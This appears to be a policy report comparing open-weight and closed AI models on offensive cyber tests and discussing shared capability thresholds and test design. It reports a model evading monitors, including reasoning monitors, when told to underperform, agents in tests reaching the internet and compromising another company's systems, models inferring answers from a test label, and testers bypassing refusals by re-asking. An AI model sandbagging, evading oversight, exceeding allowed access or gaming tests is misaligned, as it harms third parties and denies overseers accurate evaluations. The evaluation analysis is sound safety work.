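The testers disabled the American models' safeguards but ran Kimi K3 as Moonshot served it, with safeguards that did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench. The gap on that benchmark is too wide for this to change the conclusion.

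The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 lagged more in hacking than in general ability. If Moonshot had trained it partly on Claude's answers, few of those answers would have contained advanced attacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. Kimi K3 could then have picked up Claude's general skills without learning to write exploits. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot had put less effort into security tasks. If the distillation explanation is right, safeguards on closed models slow the spread of a capability to other developers as well as its misuse by customers.

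### Kimi K3.1 Pro: level with Mythos 5 on three ranges

Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the model with Mythos 5 on three new ranges, all with stronger security than The Last Ones. The set-ups and scores below come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

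| Range | Set-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Attacker starts inside a small company network; antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods switched off, signed traffic | 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 attempts; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Attacker starts outside with no login details and one vulnerable website to aim at; patched machines, accounts with fewer privileges | 1 of 10 attempts | None; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
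| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known way in | None of 12 attempts | None of 12 attempts |

Both models used the same harness, which had the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, but no internet connection. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but didn't need to do the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks even without a jailbreak. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

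With 10 to 12 attempts per range, AISI could not rule out modest differences between the models. Its ranges again had no defenders or incident response, both Doing Life networks contained a planted route, and none of the three ranges used cloud services. AISI also did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind in July. The evidence that the models match is therefore fairly good for intrusions into networks with ordinary protection, but it does not cover writing difficult exploits.

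Even that limited match matters for the June orders, because if Lutnick had left the licence requirement in place, the foreign military-intelligence users he was worried about could still have downloaded a model with similar intrusion skills by the end of November, and Moonshot could not have stopped them. The timing fits the early end of the 6 to 12 months that Cheng and colleagues forecast in May.

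### Four months or seven?

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had given a lag of 6 to 10 months.

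The July estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because AISI has few ranges and many short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

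DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, also lagged further behind on The Last Ones than on the short tasks, and the difference was larger. On the short tasks it matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed by 6 to 7 months in cyber capability (*Open-weight models*). This overlaps with the upper part of AISI's range. A month or two separates the organisations' estimates, but AISI's own tests of GLM-5.2 differed by at least that much. Any estimate that gives more weight to long attacks is likely to show a longer lag.

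Estimates of the lag can also depend on when they were made. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from before the April 2026 jumps. After those jumps, the lag behind the new frontier kept growing until an open model caught up. Epoch AI published its figure in the same month that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the figure may not include that model.

The length of the lag also depends on what counts as a release. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which is why AISI says the lag has "broadly held". But Moonshot did not publish the weights until November, five months or more after Mythos 5. The November date is the important one for a regulator, because before then Moonshot could have restricted or withdrawn the model.

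Open models seem to lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability. In the spring, Epoch AI found that on its overall capability index, the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. A regulator relying on a general index would therefore expect open models to reach a hacking capability earlier than they actually do. Kimi K3 is the clearest case. Its general scores are close to the frontier, but it scored less than half the leading models' average on ExploitBench.

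### A frontier that doubles every few months

The same lag in months is a larger gap in capability when the leading models are improving quickly. AISI tracks this improvement by estimating the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of its short tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

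In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, using results since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI performance on software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

At the February rate, a lag of *t* months means the leading closed models can handle tasks 2^(*t*/4.7) times as long as the leading open ones. The ratio is about 1.8 for a lag of 4 months and about 2.8 for 7 months. This conversion is rough, since AISI fitted its curve to a few models and warns against treating it as a prediction.

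Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but AISI could not measure by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a task length. AISI keeps the limit to compare new models with old ones, but the resulting figures understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

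The sudden improvement in spring also explains why the danger from open models grew while the lag held steady. Open models still arrive some months after the closed ones they match, but those that arrived in late 2026 were catching up with the much stronger closed models of that spring and early summer.

### Cheap models that are good enough

An attacker does not always need the best model. In August, XBOW tested a group of cheaper, middle-tier models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. They could largely do moderately complex hacking tasks that took many steps, which models in this tier had struggled with six months earlier.

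Low prices partly offset the remaining weakness because users can run a cheap model many times. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that cheaper models given more time can "leapfrog the big frontier model". He said extra time used to help little because an open-source model working on a long task "would just get lost".

In AISI's July figures, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models always solved. At those prices, somebody could run V4-Pro more than forty times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. But repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, and V4-Pro's poor result on The Last Ones suggests that its chance may be very small for long attacks. The price difference was smaller between GLM-5.2 ($6.12) and Opus 4.6 ($15.17), which are closer in ability.

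Epoch AI reported a more worrying result in late October. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, and a careful reader can locate a flaw from its fix. The exploits were "one-click", so they required very little from a victim. The result is compatible with Kimi K3's failure to reach the top of ExploitBench in July, since the browser and the budget were different, but it makes those July scores a poor guide to what cheap models can now do with a known flaw.

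These models also have weak safeguards against misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the safety non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by asking again.

### Separate discoveries in cryptography

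On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

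Since the companies published no details, outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weaknesses or how much human experts contributed. Still, two developers apparently reached a new and dangerous level of ability at about the same time, before either had released a model with it. The public learned of Mythos Preview in April and of its rival some weeks later. This time, an order naming one company's model would never have covered every model with the capability.

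The developers could still limit what customers did. Martin writes that the National Security Agency had reportedly pressed AI companies to curb this kind of research, and that on 8 December Anthropic announced a block on code-breaking work with Claude for every customer. The block will presumably have gaps, like Fable 5's classifiers, but Anthropic can improve the block as it learns of them. The developer of an open-weight model could apply a block only to the copies it hosts.

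### What open models cannot yet do

The clearest remaining gap is Zero Energy, the range on which both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It follows many recommended security practices. The builders planted no route into it, so a model has to find one they did not know about.

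OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the UK AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

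Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the difference between models was large. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 23 of its completed runs, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had no successes in 24. It is less clear how many closed developers have reached this level, because AISI's report covered only OpenAI's models. AISI says it expects to test frontier models from other companies.

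Open models may also lag behind the leading American models in writing reliable exploits. In July the leading American models achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. AISI's December comparison did not test this skill. GLM 5.3's Firefox exploits suggest that open models have improved since July, but only at exploiting flaws that others had already found and fixed.

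The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if open models lag by 4 to 7 months, one of similar ability would appear between March and June. That would be a large jump for open models, which had not solved Zero Energy even once by December.

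## Defining one capability threshold and testing every model against it

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models and left similar ones alone. Defining the threshold by what a model can do, and testing every developer's models the same way, would avoid this inconsistency. Several companies already have cyber thresholds in their safety policies, but they wrote them separately, so a model can cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. A shared definition also needs a shared test, because two testers can apply the same definition to the same model and reach different conclusions.

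### Current company thresholds

The table gives shortened versions of six developers' thresholds. OpenAI's two levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's entry reflects version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. The other entries come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and were correct in January. All six companies belong to the Forum, an industry body.

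| Company and level | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
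| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help, beyond public research and tools, in discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Microsoft, High | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
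| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network with best-practice protection, automatically and from start to finish |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold |

In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise its framework. The existing wording of the Critical level was still current in September, when the company first applied it, to GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same scale and placed both at Critical, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

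OpenAI has been less consistent about High. In a later post, it counts a model as High if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. That is a lower bar than the framework's, since a model can help a skilled attacker a great deal without automating anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, had criticised the original wording for overlooking such help and for being vague.

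Google DeepMind's entry comes from version 3.0 of its framework, dated September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still quoted that version in July 2026.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's main safety policy had a cyber category for models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, but it left the exact threshold and the required safeguards for later. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either. The thresholds in version 3.4 cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber skills, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate Anthropic compliance document contains risk tiers for cyber attacks. However, no threshold in the main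 policy would require the company to add safeguards because of a cyber result.

Most existing thresholds leave a lot to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers have no agreed meaning for "significant" help and little agreement on what best-practice security is. Magic, a smaller developer, has a more quantitative threshold. According to Jackson and colleagues, one of its conditions is that the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold.

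OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra shows how much the threshold's wording leaves to interpretation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the experts supervising this kind of test could step in for safety but could not offer the model ideas. These results are strong, but the Critical level requires exploits in "many" systems, and another company could reasonably have decided that a browser and an operating system are not many.

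### One model, different verdicts

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026, added safeguards, and published the results behind the rating. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High. It triggered nothing in Anthropic's own policy, which had no cyber threshold.

Although its policy had no cyber capability threshold, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which was stricter than anything OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Anthropic was not careless, but outsiders could not have predicted its decision from the policy.

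The thresholds also differ in kind, because OpenAI's levels depend on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow. If a new model completed The Last Ones in a few attempts out of ten, that would be good evidence that it had reached OpenAI's High level. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, somebody would also have to estimate who would use the model and how much damage they would do, so the same model could be High at OpenAI and below Google DeepMind's threshold.

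Amazon's threshold includes a comparison with what is already public, so a new model may give attackers no "material" extra help if an equally capable open-weight model is available. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, so the open-weight model would not affect its assessment.

A cyber range cannot show whether a model meets a threshold based on how much it helps people, because no person takes part in the test. Measuring that help requires a controlled trial in which one group attempts hacking tasks with the model and another uses ordinary resources such as a search engine. A shared threshold based on what a model can do alone is easier to test, but it misses some of the help the model gives to human attackers.

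### Three floors

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, or floors, and any company could set stricter ones. The floors correspond to assisted multi-step operations, autonomous discovery of vulnerabilities, and autonomous end-to-end intrusion against hardened targets. A model that crosses a floor would need stronger safeguards, and whether the developer may release it would be decided separately.

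The paper gives an exact rule only for the assisted-operation floor. A model crosses this floor if it completes the whole of the cyber range The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per run, a fixed harness and a number of runs chosen beforehand. The rule doesn't set a percentage because any particular figure would need defending, whereas a first completion marks a real change, since no model completed the range before 2026. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed the floor in April. The floor does not depend on the paper's model of expected harm.

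For discovery, they suggest CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to demonstrate real, catalogued vulnerabilities. They consider this floor already crossed for open-source programs. TitanCA, a pipeline of AI agents, has reported 203 confirmed zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers did not know about.

The scheme's lowest threshold is too high. A model that completes 32 steps alone is doing far more than assisting someone, and the paper elsewhere treats The Last Ones as the test for end-to-end intrusion. Assisted attacks also began well before any model could have crossed this threshold. Jackson and colleagues recount how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a single month in early 2025 and demand ransoms.

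Models also do not necessarily cross the floors in order. Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding vulnerabilities but did not complete The Last Ones in any of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues accept that skills advance at different speeds, and they track each one separately, so the scheme works better as a set of tests than as a sequence of levels.

The threshold for hardened targets needs a harder cyber range than The Last Ones, such as AISI's Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would meet a threshold set on that range, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 have not yet been shown to meet it.

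The Frontier Model Forum recommends using many kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a single evaluation rarely shows this clearly. This is sensible inside a company, but outsiders have trouble checking an overall judgement, and a company under commercial pressure can give less weight to an inconvenient result. A regulator could instead run several tests and apply the extra duties if a model clearly passes any one of them, since a model's exploits are no less dangerous if it is bad at intrusion.

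### Tasks and grading

A test stops measuring skill when the model has already seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, the model received the description and fix for a flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different, later flaw and used it to take control of the target.

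OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. A common test would need either new tasks like these for every round or secret tasks, like those in the US government's classified benchmark.

Grading can also go wrong. OpenAI found that the public grading program for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) discovered, in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, that an early version of their own program had produced a perfect score by reading the answers from comments in the test code.

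The same researchers show how far off an AI grader can be. They had five copies of a small model attack the safeguards of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 225 times each, with requests for explosives instructions, a phishing email and help with hacking. The AI grader for Claude's answers scored 40% of the attacks as successful. One of the researchers then read those answers and found nothing usable in any of them. The grader had often counted well-structured refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o, a different grader scored 61% of the attacks as successful, compared with 46% in the researcher's reading.

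Only one person did the reading, and they kept no record of individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide scored Claude between 2% and 12%, and found GPT-4o far more likely to help. A regulator with a limit of 30% on the original measure would have failed both models and missed the difference between them. This is less of a problem with cyber ranges, where a model either obtains the protected data or does not.

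### What the harness contributes

Riegler and colleagues also measured how much the software around a model contributes to a hacking result. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities and some harmless code that looked suspicious. Copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, then searched the program in two stages.

First, the copies read the source code, using hand-written patterns that flagged risky lines. The harness then ran the program on hand-made inputs and the model's variations on them, while a standard debugging tool checked for memory errors. The full system found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes on a laptop.

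The researchers then removed the patterns, the hand-made inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. The same model could not trigger a crash from any of the nine flaws. It pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and correctly named the type of flaw for one. Conventional tools had done nearly all of the system's work, and the one finding credited to the model duplicated what another part of the system had already found.

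The perfect score does not show how well the harness would work on other software, since the researchers had adjusted it over five versions to find these same nine flaws. They acknowledge this and base their argument on the gap between nine and zero. They did not test a larger model, so the experiment cannot show how much of a harness a frontier model needs.

Other evidence suggests that the harness still matters a lot for strong models. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a study of harness design in which the same model's success on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow also used a program to redesign the harness around an open-weight model. That system found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, two of them critical, although it needed 192 graphics processors for a week.

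One objection is that building a good harness takes expertise, so restricting the best models would still stop the typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues reply that policy targets states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a harness once somebody publishes it. The argument about copying is stronger, because the NCSC traced part of the autumn rise in attacks to easily available hacking frameworks. The argument about states and organised criminals doesn't fit company thresholds well, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that most of them concern low-skilled attackers.

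Another objection is that restrictions give defenders time even if attackers eventually catch up. Riegler and colleagues agree, but think the extra time mostly protects particular products against particular exploits, since a second developer had the same general capability within weeks.

They concede that their argument also gives one reason to restrict access. A developer's test measures only what the model can do with that developer's prompts, tools and budget, and someone with a better harness may get more out of it. If the developer cannot tell how much more, limiting access is a reasonable precaution.

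A common test could run each model in two harnesses. The first would be the same for every model, so that scores are comparable. The second would be the best that the developer or an outside team could build for that model, which is closer to what a determined attacker would use. Testers could also run a very weak model in each harness as a control, to measure how much the harness contributes by itself.

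### Token budget, safeguards and effort

Performance on The Last Ones rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might therefore finish with a billion, so a threshold has no definite meaning unless it specifies a token budget.

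Giving every model the same number of tokens still makes for an unequal comparison, because models differ in price and in how many tokens they need. On one reverse-engineering benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved far more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol with about a quarter of the output. Because attackers care about cost, it would be more informative to report success at several budgets, in tokens and in dollars, and to apply the threshold at one of them.

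The tester should also switch the safeguards off, because the threshold is about ability. The Forum describes further tests with the safeguards in place and close to release. Testing late is important because late training can change what a model can do.

Testing without safeguards carries risk. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during outside tests of this kind. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so that the models could fetch tools as a real attacker would. Separately, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI now runs that test offline. A common test would have to specify what network access models get, both for safety and because models with extra tools may score higher.

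Even with everything else fixed, a model could fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model evaded monitors, including those that read its reasoning. This is not evidence that it underperforms without being instructed to. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which would make deliberate underperformance easier.

To check whether a model is failing deliberately, a tester could look for unexplained drops between similar tasks, disguise some tasks as ordinary work, and briefly train the model on solved examples. If its score then jumped, either the model had been underperforming deliberately or the original harness had limited its performance. None of these checks is conclusive. But deliberate failure can only lower a model's score, so a genuine pass still counts as meeting the threshold.

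### How many runs

With ten runs, chance can strongly affect the measured success rate. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for a model's true success rate, calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method that Anterola and colleagues use.

| Successes in 10 runs | 95% interval for the true rate | Lower end above zero? | Lower end above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | No | No |
| 1 | 0.25% to 45% | Yes | No |
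| 2 | 2.5% to 56% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Yes | Yes |

The lower end is the true success rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. For one success in ten attempts, it is the *p* that solves 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, or about 0.0025.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model crosses their bottom floor when the lower end of the interval around its success rate is above zero. They want to keep the verdict from depending on a single noisy run, but under this rule it still can. One success puts the lower end above zero, however many runs there were, because a model that can never succeed would have none. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and that one run would have been enough for it to cross the floor.

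The rule also makes the result depend heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 runs and a 63% chance in 100.

There is still a case for counting a single success. A 32-step intrusion can't be completed by guessing, so one genuine completion shows that the model is capable of it. If that is the intended threshold, a regulator could write "at least one success in ten runs" and check the successful run for errors in the set-up, with no need for a confidence interval.

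A threshold about reliability needs a stricter rule. If the lower end of the estimated range for a model's success rate has to exceed 5%, the model needs three successes in ten. GPT-5.5 would have missed this threshold when AISI first reported two completions, then met it when AISI later reported three. The stricter rule also misses many capable models, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would get three or more successes only about a third of the time.

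More runs reduce both kinds of error. With 40 runs, the lower end of the interval exceeds 5% if the model succeeds at least six times. A model with a true success rate of 20% would then cross the threshold about 84% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% about 1% of the time.

Comparing two models is even harder. Mythos Preview's later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 on the first count. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a *p*-value of about 0.17, meaning that if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 17% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference. The evidence that Mythos Preview itself improved between versions, from 3 completed runs to 6, is even weaker, with a *p*-value of 0.37.

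But it would be a mistake to conclude that the models are equal. Ten runs each are too few to show that. Suppose a regulator wants to establish that two models' success rates lie within 20 percentage points of each other, and that both really succeed about 30% of the time. With a 5% risk of wrongly declaring them equivalent and an 80% chance of confirming it when they are, each model needs about

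2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90 runs.

The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on the easier of the two ranges where either succeeded falls well short of this. Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 2 of 10. The 95% interval for the difference, by Newcombe's method, runs from Kimi being about 26 percentage points worse to about 43 points better.

Ninety runs would cost about $15,000 at $168 each, the cost of a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. A government that wants to restrict one company's product but not another's can reasonably spend that much to find out whether the two differ.

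The rule also has to state how to combine the runs. OpenAI's ExploitBench score gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the target. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would get full credit for about 83% of the flaws. A best-of-five score may well be the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but a regulator should not compare it with an average over single runs.

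### When every model passes

A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI has retired both automated tests it used for its High level because they were saturated: an internal set of capture-the-flag tasks and a benchmark called CVE-Bench. ExploitBench soon became saturated too. In July the leading American models averaged 76% on it in tests by AISI and CAISI, and by September GPT-6 Astra had a full score even at its lowest effort setting, though OpenAI may not have scored the test in the same way as AISI and CAISI.

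Anterola and colleagues require a test to leave room for higher scores, to have given consistent results when others repeated it, and to measure something related to real harm. They reject Cybench, an older set of capture-the-flag tasks, because models already score about 93%. They keep CyberGym because the top score in a 2025 study was about 20%. GPT-5.5 has since scored 81.8% on part of CyberGym in OpenAI's harness. These two scores don't show how much of the increase came from the model, the harness or the choice of tasks, but CyberGym may leave less room for higher scores than the proposal assumes.

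A saturated test can show that a model is above a low threshold, but not whether it has reached a higher one. To test for the higher threshold, a regulator needs tests that today's best models mostly fail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one such test, FrontierCyber, on which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which tests whether a model can escape from the kinds of software used to contain AI models, GPT-6 Astra solved 10 of 22 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

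Such tests take months to build and may not last, as AISI found with Zero Energy. A regulator would have to start building the next test before models pass the current one.

### Showing that a model is below the line

A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties can argue that its model cannot do the dangerous task even with its safeguards off, which is called an inability argument. The developer has to show that the model failed its tests because it lacks the capability, and not because the harness was poor, the budget was small or the model did not try.

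The effect of a threshold depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Under the floor that Anterola and colleagues propose, a model counts as below the threshold until it succeeds at the test. OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened security and paused any work on the model that did not meet the new standard, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical.

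The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about a model with no successes in ten runs. The model has not crossed the proposed floor, but its true success rate could be as high as 31%, so nobody has shown that it is safely below the floor. The model would have to fail 72 runs in a row for the upper end of the interval to fall below 5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12 failures on Zero Energy are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

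Putting the burden on the developer is safer, but requiring 72 long runs in a first-rate harness for every small model would be wasteful. The Forum suggests a less demanding first step, which uses training compute to select the models worth examining and compares them with a reference model to see whether they are materially more capable. Only models close to the threshold would need the full test.

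Easy tests are the most useful for arguing that a model lacks a capability. A model that keeps failing on the undefended network in The Last Ones, even with a good harness and a generous budget, is very unlikely to succeed against a well-defended company. Success on that network is much weaker evidence that the model could succeed against such a company.

OpenAI uses this reasoning in biology to argue that GPT-6 Astra is below its Critical level. One test requires the model to predict how small changes to a protein affect its function, given about half of the measurements. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate that the model lacks the more dangerous skill. It set the warning level at 0.60 after surveying 14 outside experts. The ordinary model scored 0.40, and a version trained to refuse nothing scored 0.35. Both versions also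 stayed below the warning levels on two other tests.

Testing every model against one capability threshold is useful for cyber because outsiders can see the threshold and how far a model fell short of it. However, OpenAI admits that the warning levels were hard to set. The margin below the threshold also has to allow for better harnesses developed after the test, especially if the model is open-weight.

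Anthropic's policy is looser about the risks it does cover. The company thinks it is too early to specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. It accepts that developers will disagree about what makes an argument strong, and would prefer outside bodies to judge. An argument can account for a saturated test or a new kind of attack, which a fixed score cannot. But it also lets a developer choose its evidence after seeing the results, so a regulator would do well to fix the tests and pass marks first and allow argument only about whether the tests still measure the right thing.

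Somebody should read a test's records even when the model scores far below the threshold, because the test may still be faulty. One of OpenAI's retired biology tests is an example. The model had to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, and the warning level was 30%. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. The model was not supposed to know how many of the five were correct, but OpenAI found that some interim versions had worked it out from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

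## Comparing a new model with those already available

A capability test shows what a model can do, but not whether releasing it would give attackers anything they cannot already get. Anthropic made this point in June 2026, when it found that several other models could produce the disputed outputs of Fable 5. If a regulator accepts this argument, its decision on one model will depend on what other developers have already released. If it rejects the argument, it may hold back a model without making anyone safer.

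Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that from tools and models people can already get. A regulator estimates it by subtracting the expected harm without the release from the expected harm with it, keeping everything else on the market the same. The alternative is to judge a model on its absolute risk, meaning what it could do or the harm it could cause regardless of what else is available.

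Absolute rules often include a comparison too, but with a fixed baseline. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if the harm was not possible without frontier AI, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons uses a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. A rival's new model changes none of these baselines, but under a marginal-risk rule the baseline moves with every release, and the dispute is largely about whether it should.

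### An invented example with three releases

Suppose cyber attacks cause 100 units of harm a year when no model has a certain capability. Three developers then build equally capable models that have it. Harm would rise to 160 units with one of these models available, 165 with two and 167 with three. The first adds the most harm because most attackers need only one model. The others still add a little, for instance by lowering prices or by serving a user whom the first developer has banned.

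The table applies two rules to these invented figures. The marginal rule allows a release to add at most 10 units to the current total. The absolute rule treats each model as if it were the only one and allows it to add at most 10 units to what the total would be with no models.

| Release | Total harm afterwards | Harm added | Marginal rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
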